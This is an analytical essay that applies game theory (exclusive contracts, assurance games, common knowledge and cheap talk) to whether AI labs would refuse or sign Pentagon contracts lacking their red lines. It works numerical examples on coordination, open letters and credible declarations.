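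*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) argues that a newcomer may need a minimum number of customers to survive. If there are 100 customers and it needs 15, the monopolist only has to sign 86 of them to exclusive contracts. A customer who expects the others to sign thinks the newcomer will fail anyway, so they lose nothing by signing and will do it for almost no payment. If everyone expects everyone else to refuse, nobody signs. The customers are in an assurance game, and the monopolist profits when they fail to coordinate.

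The monopolist can improve its chances by approaching customers one at a time, with each decision public. In a numerical example, Rasmusen and colleagues suppose that it needs 90 signatures out of 100, that monopoly is worth 10 per customer to it, and that each customer loses 14. Buying 90 signatures at full price would cost 1,260 and bring in only 1,000. But suppose it has already paid 70 customers 14 each. It would then willingly pay another 280 for the last 20 signatures, because the earlier money is already spent and the remaining 30 customers are worth 300 to it. The next ten customers can see that refusing would not stop the scheme, so they sign for nothing, and then the others do too. Even the first 70 may sign for nothing if they foresee this.

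Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected part of the analysis in 2000 by separating two kinds of offer. If the monopolist must offer every customer the same terms, it depends on their failure to coordinate. If it can offer different terms, it can pay some customers enough to sign whatever the others do, then sign the rest cheaply. Economists call this *divide and conquer*. In their *Naked Exclusion* reply (2000), Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley welcomed the correction and stressed that such contracts are normally too expensive. The contracts work only under limited conditions, including a minimum scale for firms in the industry.

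With AI labs the roles are reversed, since one buyer is collecting signatures from several suppliers, but the same method works. At c = 4, lab A already prefers to sign if B signs. A premium slightly above 1 makes it prefer to sign even if B refuses. B can then expect A to sign, so it gets −5 by signing and −7 by refusing, and it signs without a premium. The buyer has spent a little over 1 to move the two labs from a joint payoff of 0 to one of about −9. If the buyer instead promised A the premium only if B refuses, B would still sign, and the buyer would get both signatures without paying anything.

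Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* generalises the method to many agents whose choices affect one another. The party offering the contracts ranks the agents and makes acceptance the first agent's best choice whatever the others do. It then works down the list, relying at each step on the acceptances already secured. A buyer of AI would naturally start with the lab that has the fewest objections.

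All this depends on B knowing that A has a reason to sign. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) shows that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when everyone can see them, but not when offers are private and a recipient who gets an unexpected offer doesn't revise its beliefs about what the others received. This complicates the employees' theory that the Pentagon's strategy needed the labs to be ignorant of one another. Such ignorance helps a buyer who relies on fear alone, but a buyer who has paid for one lab's signature wants the other labs to know about it.

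Experimental evidence on secrecy is mixed. Landeo and Spier (2007), in a study also titled *Naked Exclusion*, found that secret offers weakened the seller. Boone, Müller and Suetens, in another study with that title, found that treating buyers differently increased exclusion only when the seller could pay them secretly and one at a time. The Pentagon's private talks with each lab look more like the setup in the second study, but neither experiment included a buyer who could blacklist people.

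Letting the signatories talk has a clearer effect. In the published version of their study, Landeo and Spier (2009) report that when the seller had to make equal offers, communication among the buyers reduced exclusion and drew more generous offers from the seller. When the seller could offer buyers different terms, communication led it to divide and conquer instead, and exclusion was more likely than under equal offers. Labs that begin talking to each other should therefore expect the buyer to start offering them different terms.

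OpenAI's request that the Pentagon offer every lab the same terms looks more important in this light, because equal terms rule out a special deal for one lab. In the running example, however, equal terms raise the buyer's bill only from just over 1 to just over 2, since a premium slightly above 1 for every signer makes signing the dominant strategy for both labs. That may be a trivial sum for a defence ministry.

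The buyer also benefits from controlling the timing. Rasmusen and colleagues mention offers that expire suddenly, before customers have time to confer, and Hegseth's three-day ultimatum to Anthropic was somewhat similar. Rasmusen and colleagues also note that making an offer can itself shape expectations, because a customer may reason that nobody would propose such a contract without expecting the others to sign. A public memo requiring every supplier to accept "any lawful use" could have a similar effect on labs.

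### "Someone else will sign anyway"

Executives who sign contracts they dislike often say that a rival would have taken the work. If B is certain to sign, they are right that the harm will happen regardless, and h drops out of A's decision. But A still has to compare the cost c with v/2 + r, which is 6, so a lab with c = 7 should refuse even though its refusal won't prevent the harm.

For a lab with c between 3 and 6, the argument is only as good as the prediction it relies on. Both labs may use the argument and predict each other's behavior correctly, even though each would have refused if it had expected the other to refuse. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't need the argument, though it may find it useful in public.

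The argument also assumes that B's model is as good as A's. If it is weaker, the harm with B alone on the contract might be 2.5 instead of 5. At c = 4, A then gets −4.5 by refusing alone and −5 by signing alongside B, so it should refuse. This mattered in February 2026, when Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems, as Axios reported. OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models were available only on unclassified ones. Anthropic's refusal could therefore at least slow the Pentagon down. But the military's reliance on Claude also gave officials a reason to threaten Anthropic harder than they would a supplier they could replace in a week.

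Whether people accept the excuse seems to depend on what those around them think of the act. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) describes experiments in which a competitor could complete a deal that a more scrupulous person had turned down. An earlier version (2017) reported that participants did not use the excuse where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to use it where no norm existed. The published version is more cautious, reporting only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. If the effect is real, a red line that the whole field recognises could restrain a lab even when it expects to be replaced, because the norm would add to c in the example.

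Larger markets may weaken that restraint. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) use arms suppliers as an example of the replacement argument. Their experiment compared markets where people traded single units with markets where they traded several, and moral restraint eroded completely in the multi-unit markets. The main cause was the belief that others would trade anyway. They also point to a simpler mechanism, in which the least scrupulous trader determines how much everyone trades.

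One supplier with no objection can do the same to a group of labs. Suppose the example also includes a lab C, with c = 0 and a model good enough for the job. C signs whatever the others do. If A and B each have c = 4, both now do better to sign, even with the contract split three ways, because that gives them about −6.3 instead of −7. Any remedy has to change C's payoffs or ensure that its model is a poor substitute. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms by late February, so how much reason OpenAI and Google had to reassure each other depended partly on how useful Grok was.

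### What the RAND model assumes

The most careful attempt to draw the same boundary for AI concerns the race between countries to build artificial general intelligence. In the model built by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop the technology first. That country gets A and the other gets the smaller amount B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either imposes a cost c on both. (In this model c is the shared catastrophe risk, closer to h in the contract example than to the signer's private cost.)

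A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing, so its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, they are in an assurance game, a coordination game with two equilibria. Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so the gain is 2. With c = 1, accelerating alone yields 7 and mutual restraint yields 6, so both accelerate. With c = 3, accelerating alone yields 5, so mutual restraint can hold.

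Despite the report's title, Abraham and colleagues conclude that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only when both countries think the advantage of being first outweighs the risk. The same logic applies at the lower boundary of the contract example, where a lab weighs the gain from defecting alone against the harm and cost of doing so.

The two models differ at the upper boundary. In the RAND model, both countries suffer the loss as soon as either accelerates, so a country can't avoid it by holding back, and racing is always the best response to a rival that races. In the other model, a lab that crosses a red line it signed suffers a loss of its own, because staff and customers leave. If that loss is large enough, the lab will hold back even if its rivals don't.

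The RAND model also has no buyer. The prize and the risks come from the technology, and nobody adjusts them to break up cooperation, as the Pentagon could with premiums and threats. Abraham and colleagues also assume two identical countries that move simultaneously and agree about all the payoffs, and they list each of these assumptions as a limitation. None of these assumptions holds in the Pentagon case, where the labs had different objections, moved one after another, and could not see what the others stood to lose.

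Their extension to repeated choices is more relevant to procurement. If the technology may arrive in any round but is unlikely to arrive soon, each country also cares about its returns in the meantime. Suppose both threaten to race forever after a single defection. As the chance of arrival in any one round approaches zero, they can sustain mutual restraint if it gives them higher returns per round than mutual racing. Labs negotiate with the Pentagon repeatedly, so a lab tempted to defect on one contract may worry about how its rivals will respond on the next. The threat works only if rivals can detect the defection, which is difficult when contracts are classified.

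### Evidence that would identify the game

Which game a lab is in depends on whether it would sign with the buyer if it knew that every capable rival would refuse. Surveying its executives won't reliably settle this, because even a lab in a prisoner's dilemma wants its rivals to refuse, and so has reason to say it would hold the line if the others did.

The order of events is more informative. In a two-lab assurance game, if the lab that moves first makes a firm public refusal, the other should refuse too. But Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026 and OpenAI signed the next day, which looks like evidence that OpenAI would have signed whatever Anthropic did.

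The inference is weaker than it looks because there were more than two labs and the buyer was making threats. OpenAI could have preferred joint refusal and still signed because it expected Google to sign, thought Grok was an adequate substitute, or feared being blacklisted itself. Ruling out these explanations would require a case in which a lab signed even though it had no capable rival left and no punishment to fear.

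OpenAI may also not have "signed" in the sense of the example, since it says it kept its red lines. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* that OpenAI seemed to have accepted the same language that Anthropic had rejected as meaningless. Lawfare noted that OpenAI had not identified the type of contract or published the full text, and that any analysis without them was incomplete. If the limits are real, OpenAI found an option that the two-choice game leaves out, and its decision is little evidence of whether it would have crossed the line.

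Anthropic's conduct is easier to interpret. It refused under threat, knowing that a rival might replace it, which is how a lab with c above 6 behaves in the example. But a lab that holds one red line regardless of its rivals may still take them into account on another. Curry reports in *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* that, at around the same time, Anthropic cited competitive pressure when it dropped a pledge not to train or release systems unless it could guarantee their safety in advance.

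Estimates of v and c would help too. The 2025 contracts had a ceiling of $200 million each, but a lab may value a place on classified networks far above the fee because it brings later business and goodwill. As evidence on c, Curry notes a surge of people uninstalling ChatGPT after OpenAI's deal. The uninstalls indicate how much signing hurt OpenAI, but not how much harm it expected, which is what mattered to its decision on 27 February. A lab that has seen such a reaction might enter its next negotiation with a higher c, which could put it in a different game.

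The buyer's behaviour is also evidence of which game the labs are in. If signing were dominant for every lab, the Pentagon could have made its offer and waited. A buyer that threatens a lab probably doubts that the lab would sign otherwise, although it may also be making an example of the lab to warn future suppliers. Premiums for signing first, or penalties that apply even if every lab refuses, would be stronger evidence, because a buyer has little reason to use either unless it thinks the labs might otherwise refuse together.

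Internal records would be better evidence than any of this. Anthropic's lawsuit made its exchanges with the Pentagon public. Similar records from OpenAI or Google might show whether anyone had asked what their company would do if the other refused, and what executives planned to do.

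## How to make a declaration common knowledge

In the contract example, a lab whose cost of signing is c = 4 should refuse only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to refuse. The rival is making the same calculation, so Lab A's declaration has to persuade Lab B that A wants to refuse. A also has to believe that B is persuaded, because A will sign if it thinks B still has doubts.

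In February 2026, the labs learned a good deal about each other from internal messages that newspapers reported. The Decoder knew of the letter from Google's AI staff to Jeff Dean only through the New York Times, and Sam Altman's memo to OpenAI's employees became public through the Wall Street Journal. Once a national newspaper has printed a memo, people in the industry can assume that their rivals have heard of it too. But Altman was writing to his own staff, so Google's executives couldn't tell whether he would have said the same to them or whether OpenAI expected them to rely on it.

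A private call between two chief executives avoids that problem because each hears the other respond, but it does little for a third lab. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2002) shows that joint action can still fail among more than two players who meet openly in groups but never all together. If lab A has talked to B, and B has talked to C, A still has to guess what C heard and how C interpreted it.

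### Messages that confirm messages

Even two labs can fail to reach common knowledge if they rely on written messages and confirmations. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, proved this for two players, only one of whom learns which game they are in. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, use the example of two generals planning an attack, and their version of the argument also applies to the contract example.

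Suppose B isn't sure what A's cost of signing is. There is a 10% chance that it is 2, which makes signing dominant for A. Otherwise it is 4, like B's, and A's computer automatically sends B a message to that effect. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 5% chance of being lost. The executives then see how many messages their own computer has sent and decide whether to sign.

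| What happened | Probability | Who can't tell this row from the next |
|---|---|---|
| A's cost is 2, so it sent nothing | 0.100 | B |
| A's cost is 4, but its first message went missing | 0.045 | A |
| The first message arrived, but B's confirmation went missing | 0.043 | B |
| B's confirmation arrived, but A's reply went missing | 0.041 | A |

The table continues forever, with each row slightly less likely than the one above.

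If B receives nothing, one of the first two rows applies. The first is more than twice as likely as the second, so B assigns a 69% probability to A being a lab that signs regardless, and B signs.

Suppose A has sent its first message and heard nothing back. Either the message or B's confirmation went missing. A lost message is slightly more likely, because the confirmation could go missing only if the message had arrived. A therefore thinks there is about a 49% chance that B received the message. Even if B would refuse after receiving it, that is well below the two-thirds chance A would need to prefer refusing. A expects about −3.6 from refusing and −3.1 from signing, so it signs.

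B is in much the same position in the third row. It has received and confirmed A's message, but it thinks there is only a 49% chance that its confirmation arrived. If the confirmation didn't arrive, A signs, as we have just seen, so B signs too. The same reasoning applies to every later row. When A's cost is 4, there is a 60% chance that at least ten messages arrive. Both labs then know that A would like to refuse, know that the other knows it, and so on for several more levels, but they still sign.

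If each message is lost with probability ε, a lab waiting for a reply believes its last message arrived with probability (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). This is below one half however small ε is, so a more reliable network would not make the lab confident that its message arrived.

The labs would have done better with no messages, because the automatic confirmations gave each lab something new to be unsure about. Without messages, B would have relied on its original 90% belief that A's cost was 4, and joint refusal would have been an equilibrium whenever that belief was correct. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives a similar example, in which two people with no private information are both nearly certain of a fact, and lose that shared confidence once each receives some private information about it.

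The unravelling depends on p*, the critical belief. If both labs' cost of signing were 5 instead of 4, p* would be one-third, and A's 49% would be enough. A would refuse after sending its first message and B would refuse on receiving it, without any further messages. Joint signing would also remain an equilibrium, so the labs could still fail to coordinate for other reasons. Raising the cost of signing therefore lowers the confidence a lab needs and, once p* is below about one half, also protects that confidence from this kind of doubt.

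Even with p* at two-thirds, the labs can easily solve the problem by no longer confirming messages. If A sends one message and nobody expects a reply, A is 95% sure that it arrived. A can then refuse, B can refuse if it gets the message, and both refuse 95% of the time when A's cost is 4. Morris and Shin call the endless confirmations an "artificial and foolish" way to communicate. They point out that real people often can't choose how information reaches them. Labs that read about each other in leaks and anonymous briefings are in roughly the same position.

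### How much shared belief is enough

A press release cannot create absolute common knowledge, because somebody might always have missed it. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines a weaker standard, *common p-belief*. A fact is common p-belief when each person gives it a probability of at least p, each is at least that confident that all the others do the same, and so on at every further level. If p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

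Monderer and Samet call an event *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. If everyone also believes a fact with probability at least p whenever the event happens, then the fact is common p-belief whenever the event happens. Finding such an event removes the need to check every level of beliefs about others' beliefs.

Suppose an organisation publishes a joint statement showing that labs A and B both have c = 4 and that each intends to refuse if the other does. Each lab notices the statement with probability 0.95, independently of the other. Such statements are rare, so a lab that misses it assumes there wasn't one and signs. When both labs notice it, each is certain that it has read the statement itself and 95% sure that the other has too. "Both labs noticed" is therefore a 0.95-evident event, and the statement is common 0.95-belief.

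Each lab has a 95% chance of noticing the statement, independently of the other. A lab that notices it and thinks a rival who noticed will refuse therefore puts the chance of the rival refusing at 95%, above the two-thirds needed for refusing to be the better choice. It expects −0.35 from refusing and −1.2 from signing. Both labs refuse in about 90% of cases, one refuses alone in 9.5%, and both miss the statement and sign in the remaining 0.25%.

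The advantage of publicity is clearer with more labs. Suppose there are five, and each will refuse only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other four will. One public statement that each notices with probability 0.95 gives a reader 0.95⁴, or 81%, confidence that the rest have seen it. Now suppose the labs exchange private assurances instead, one from each lab to every other, with each message equally likely to arrive. A lab refuses once it has heard from all four others. When A has heard from all of them, the other labs are still waiting for sixteen messages between them, and the chance that all sixteen arrived is 44%. A signs, though every single channel was as reliable as the public one. (Publicity has limits as well. With ten labs, 0.95⁹ is 63%, and even the public statement isn't quite enough.)

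If B thinks A might see the statement, not believe it and sign anyway, B has to multiply the probability that A noticed the statement by the probability that A will refuse if it did. If there is a 95% chance that A noticed, B needs to be at least 70% sure that A will then refuse.

Morris and Shin state that if a set of choices is strictly best for everyone when the payoffs are common knowledge, it remains an equilibrium when the payoffs are common p-belief for some p below 1. But in the email game, A's wish to refuse is not common p-belief for any p of one half or more, no matter how many messages arrive.

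They report a more encouraging theorem for values of p below one half, which holds for every possible system of communication, including bad ones. If a fact is true with probability 1 − δ and everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, it is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). If there is a 10% chance that A is the kind of lab that always signs, and p* is one-third, that probability is at least 80%. The labs could rely on rumours and still have enough shared belief to refuse most of the time.

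### Private estimates of a shared cost

In the email game, labs doubt whether messages arrived. Labs may also have slightly different estimates of the payoffs. For example, each might commission its own survey of how AI researchers would react to a deal, knowing that its rival has one too. Morris and Shin cite Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, who showed in 1993 that two players who each see the true payoffs with a small private error end up in the same position as players of the email game. Economists call such situations *global games*.

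Suppose the cost of signing, c, is the same for both labs, but each has only its own estimate of it, which is usually close. Before the surveys, c could have been almost anything. A lab with an estimate well below 3 signs whatever it expects its rival to do. A lab with an estimate just above 3 would refuse if it were nearly certain that its rival would refuse. But it knows the rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower than its own as higher, and if it is lower, the rival may well sign. So the lab signs too. A lab with a slightly higher estimate then has more reason to fear that its rival will sign, and this fear spreads to labs with higher estimates. Labs with estimates above 6 refuse whatever their rivals do, so confidence that a rival will refuse spreads in the same way to labs with lower estimates.

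The two meet at the cost where a lab is indifferent between signing and refusing if it thinks its rival is equally likely to do either. In the example this is c = 4.5, above which refusing is risk dominant. If the true cost is 4 and the estimates are accurate enough, both labs sign, although both would have been willing to refuse if they had known the cost for certain and each had expected the other to refuse.

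This result is more troubling than the email game because it doesn't require a contrived messaging system. But it depends on the labs' information being private. If both labs read the same published survey, and it is precise compared with their private ones, each has a good idea of what the other thinks the cost is. Joint refusal can then be an equilibrium again at c = 4. Employees who publish how many of their colleagues object supply a shared estimate of this kind.

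### What people do in experiments

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested how much public information affects coordination. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played online in pairs as a butcher and a baker. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. This is an assurance game, and cooperating was worthwhile only when the price of hot dogs was high.

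The experiment varied what participants knew about the price. In the private condition, a messenger told only the baker. In two shared conditions, the baker also knew that the butcher knew, and in the second of these, the baker knew that the butcher knew that the baker knew. In the last condition, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

Thomas told the Harvard Gazette that about 15% of people tried to work together when they had private knowledge, 50% when they had shared knowledge and 85% when they had common knowledge (*Understanding common knowledge*, 2015). In a 2016 lecture, Pinker gave similar figures of about 10%, just under half and about 90% (Association for Psychological Science, *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*).

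Peters and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019, and FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the result as a success in its entry *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*.

| What the participant knew | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| The price | about 15% | 39% |
| Also that the partner knew it | about 50% | 43% |
| Also that the partner knew the participant knew | about 50% | 55% |
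| The price, from a public announcement | about 85% | 70% |

The replication found the same order, but the gap between private and public information shrank from about 70 percentage points to 31. It excluded 345 people and kept only 247, so its percentages are fairly rough. A loudspeaker probably makes people more willing to take the joint risk, but the size of the effect is hard to predict outside the original setting.

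In the middle rows, about half the participants took the risk, contrary to the theory. If a baker with private knowledge makes rolls, the safe choice, then a butcher who suspects he is dealing with such a baker should also play safe, and the same argument applies at each higher level of knowledge, as in the email game. People seem to stop reasoning after a step or two, and company executives may do the same.

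Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, examined what happens when people stop reasoning too soon about what others know. They told participants that two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, each knowing only their own arrival time. The colleagues want to meet in the canteen if both arrive before 9:00, and should otherwise go to their offices. Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't safely go to the canteen, because the other may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both will be in time, but the other may arrive at 8:50 and go to the office for that reason. The same problem arises at each earlier arrival time back to 8:10, so the only safe plan is never to use the canteen.

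Hardly anyone followed it. Of the 802 participants, 680 played online for a bonus that started at $10 and shrank heavily with each confident mistake. Two people who always went to their offices, and were sure of that choice, would have kept $9.80 each, but the online players kept an average of $2.36. Less than 4% of participants realised there was no safe time to agree on, and 89% said it was common knowledge at 8:10 that both had arrived before 9:00, though some may have used "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

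These players met in the canteen more than 80% of the time when both arrived before 8:50, but almost half the pairs ended up in different places when one player arrived at 8:50. Labs that act on private hints might likewise all refuse when every lab is keen to, but one could end up refusing alone when a rival is close to indifferent.

More recent work explains why people so readily take that risk. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, asked people to judge what characters in short stories believed about each other. In one story, two neighbours see a car crash in front of them. When the event was public, participants were 88% confident that the characters knew of it, and still 73% confident about a belief with six layers of "she knows that he knows". They attributed far fewer such beliefs when the characters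 had learned of the event separately, but still too many. For a public event, 63% agreed that beliefs of unlimited depth were justified, and 23% agreed even when one character did not know that the other knew.

An attempt to replicate a 2011 economics experiment on coordination failed. The replicator had not read the instructions aloud, so participants couldn't be sure that they had all received the same ones. Chen, Chen and Riyanto registered new experiments in *Common Knowledge in Coordination Games* (2017) to test whether this caused the failure. They reported in a 2018 talk, *Public knowledge in coordination games*, that removing public knowledge can make such a result disappear. If reading instructions aloud to people who already have them can make this much difference, how labs announce a red line may matter too.

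The players in these games had little at stake, and the 122 students among the canteen players knew they would win no money. Executives have more time, better advice and much more to lose, which could make them reason further and trust each other less. None of the experiments included a buyer who wanted the players to fail.

### Publishing the statement

Chwe (2001), in *Rational ritual*, applied the idea to public ceremonies. *Beyond unison*, a 2026 paper on making music together, summarises his argument: rituals generate common knowledge, which private information can't replace, however accurate it is. People standing in a circle can see one another and can see that everyone else can too. De Freitas and colleagues note that a prominent advertisement for a new technical standard similarly reassures viewers that other potential users have seen it. An open letter can reassure rival executives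 in the same way. If its organisers instead sent each company a confidential copy, every executive would read the same words but wouldn't know who else had received them.

The organisers also have to decide whether the labs should speak one after another or all at once. A lab needs less confidence in its rival to refuse first than to refuse when both choose at once. Suppose A can refuse publicly and irrevocably before B chooses. B will then refuse too if its cost of signing is 4, but will sign if it is 2. If A signs first, B signs in either case and A gets −5. A therefore does better to refuse if it thinks there is more than a 2/7 chance, about 29%, that B's cost is 4. When the two choose at once, the threshold is 67%.

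Much of this advantage depends on the commitment being irrevocable, because a lab that can still change its mind hasn't moved first. The buyer can also make leading riskier by raising the penalty for refusing alone. If the penalty rises from 2 to 5, the leader needs a 50% chance of being followed instead of 29%. Anthropic led on 26 February under a threat of this kind, and the other labs didn't follow.

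Releasing statements together protects the labs from being singled out, but only if they agree on a time. Morris and Shin consider two generals who have no common clock and whose message always arrives, either at once or after a short delay. Each wants to be sure that the other is already attacking, so each plans to wait a little longer than the other, and neither ever attacks. Two labs that each wait to be sure their rival's statement is out could likewise never publish. Setting a fixed hour solves this and lets everyone see at once if a lab misses it, but the buyer then knows how long it has to make one of them a better offer.

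Labs can also coordinate more easily on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to sign without the red line, than on a point along a scale. Morris and Shin show that people who choose a point on a continuous scale, and want to match each other, may be unable to adapt their choice to circumstances even when they have very good information about them. In their example, two friends can meet anywhere along a street with an outdoor bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. If one of them relies on a slightly unreliable forecast, the only stable arrangement is to meet at the same spot whatever the weather. Labs trying to match each other on how strict to be with each customer might have the same trouble.

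When employees make the declaration, readers need to know that the signatures are real. The organisers of the 2026 letter verified signatures but let people stay anonymous. This was a sensible compromise, but rivals can't tell whether an anonymous signatory trains the models or works in an unrelated department, and losing the former may hurt a lab far more. Requiring names would supply this information, but fewer people would probably sign. The organisers could instead publish the number of signatures from each job category, as long as the categories are large enough that managers can't guess who signed.

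In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed an open letter about AI to chief executive Andy Jassy and his senior team, as Paoli (2025) reported in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*. Other companies could learn something from it about opinion inside Amazon, but it asked nothing of them. The 2026 letter addressed the leaders of both Google and OpenAI, so each could see that the other had received the same request. It asked nothing of xAI, and any lab worried about Grok would notice the omission. But if a letter names a supplier that is certain to sign the contract, that supplier will publicly refuse to join the others, which is just as worrying.

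A visible signature count is both the most useful and the most dangerous part of an employees' letter. Suppose B thinks there is a 70% chance that A's cost of signing is 4 and a 30% chance that it is 2, which is just enough for B to refuse. A's employees then publish a letter that attracts very few signatures, a result half as likely if A's cost is 4 as if it is 2. B's estimate that the cost is 4 falls from 70% to 54%, and B signs. Because the count is public, A knows what B has seen, so A signs too, even if its cost is 4. Without the letter, both might have refused.

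Readers also need a way to judge whether the total is large. Engadget reported almost 400 signatures from Google, which could look impressive as a number but trivial as a share of Alphabet's workforce. Executives at OpenAI might reasonably have drawn either conclusion, and Google's executives couldn't know which. It would be better to compare the total with the number of staff whose work the contract depended on, if the organisers could count them.

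A running total of signatures creates another difficulty because it keeps changing. By the counts in Axios and Fortune, the 2026 letter's total roughly quadrupled between its first evening and March. An executive who looked on the Thursday couldn't know which number a rival had seen, or how high the total would go. A closing date gives everyone the same final figure, though it may come too late if the buyer has set an earlier deadline. Organisers can also avoid publicising a weak response by keeping a letter private until it has enough signatures, but rivals who hear that it is circulating may infer that support was weak if it never appears.

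The employees can't answer for their employers. Fortune reported that the Google and OpenAI staff who later supported Anthropic in court did so in a personal capacity. Rivals would learn much more from a reply by each company than from more signatures. One statement from each company, published where the others will see it, is enough. Replies shouldn't require further acknowledgement, because that would bring back the email game.

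A request for replies can also backfire. If the organisers set a deadline and only one company answers, the buyer learns which supplier to pressure, and the others' silence becomes public too. A company may be silent because its lawyers told it not to comment on a rival's plans, but a nervous competitor is likely to assume the worst. A vague reply may be no better. In April, Google could say that it opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight while signing a contract for any lawful government purpose. To be useful to a rival, a reply has to say whether the company will turn down the contract if the buyer won't accept the red line.

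## How to judge whether a declaration should be believed

A company can give that reply without meaning it. If Google promised on live television to turn down a contract, everyone in the industry would hear about it, but OpenAI's executives could still think Google was bluffing.

How much B learns from A's promise to refuse depends on how likely A would be to make it even if it planned to sign. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A will refuse, and that a lab planning to refuse always promises to. If a lab planning to sign would always make the same promise, B learns nothing. If it would make the promise only half the time, hearing it raises B's estimate from one-half to two-thirds, which is just enough for B to refuse at c = 4.

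### Two tests for cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to make, binds no one and can't be verified. The listener's response to such a statement affects the speaker too, so a speaker whose interests match the listener's has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two popular views: that nobody should believe cheap talk, and that people who can talk will always reach the best outcome.

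In theory, B can always ignore what A says. If B ignores A, A has no reason to say anything meaningful, and if A's statements are meaningless, B is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a *babbling* equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd when people share a language. They argue that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then consider why the speaker would want them to believe it.

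Two tests apply to statements about what the speaker will do. A statement is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. For example, suppose two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together, and Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2." Roberto can believe her. If he does, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she wouldn't want him to go to Eatery 2.

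In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. A lab with c = 2 gets 1 if it signs alone and 0 if both labs refuse, so it has no reason to keep a promise to refuse. It still wants its rival to believe the promise, because it gets −3 if both sign.

### Aumann's objection

The assurance game is harder to judge. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that talk may be useless there too, even though both players want the same outcome. Farrell and Rabin retell his example as a stag hunt between Artemis and Calliope. These are Artemis's payoffs, and Calliope's are the mirror image:

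| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9 | 0 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8 | 7 |

Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the statement is self-committing. But if Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and leaves her all the rabbits, and 7 if they compete for them. She therefore wants Calliope to hunt stag whatever she plans to do herself, and will make the same statement either way. Calliope can work this out, so she should learn nothing from the statement. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do."

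The contract at c = 4 has the same problem. A lab that means to sign gets −1 if its rival refuses and −5 if its rival signs too, so it also prefers that its rival refuse. "We will refuse" is therefore not self-signalling, although it is self-committing, because 0 is better than −1.

Lab B has more reason to be suspicious than Calliope does. Artemis gains 1 by misleading Calliope, but she also gives up 1 by catching rabbits when they could have shared a stag. Lab A gains 4 by misleading Lab B, because it gets the whole contract instead of half, and it gives up only 1 by signing when both labs could have refused.

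Those figures depend on the labs splitting one contract. The Pentagon eventually made agreements with eight companies, and a supplier's revenue may not have fallen by half each time another joined. If each signer received the full 8 however many signed, a lab that meant to sign would get −1 whether or not its rival signed, so it would gain nothing by misleading its rival. But joint signing would also hurt each lab less than before, so a lab would need more confidence that its rival would refuse before refusing itself. The critical belief, p*, would rise from 0.67 to 0.86.

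### Putting the blame on a lone signer

For the promise to be self-signalling, a lab has to lose more by signing alone than by signing with its rival. Raising the loss by the same amount in every case doesn't work, because signing alone still brings in an extra half of the contract. Suppose a lab loses 9 in staff and reputation if it signs while its rival refuses, but only 4 if both sign.

| | c = 2 | c = 4 | 9 if alone, 4 if both sign |
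|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A signs, B refuses | 1 | −1 | −6 |
| Both sign | −3 | −5 | −5 |
| A refuses, B signs | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Is "we will refuse" self-committing? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it self-signalling? | No | No | Yes |
| Critical belief, p* | None | 0.67 | 0.25 |

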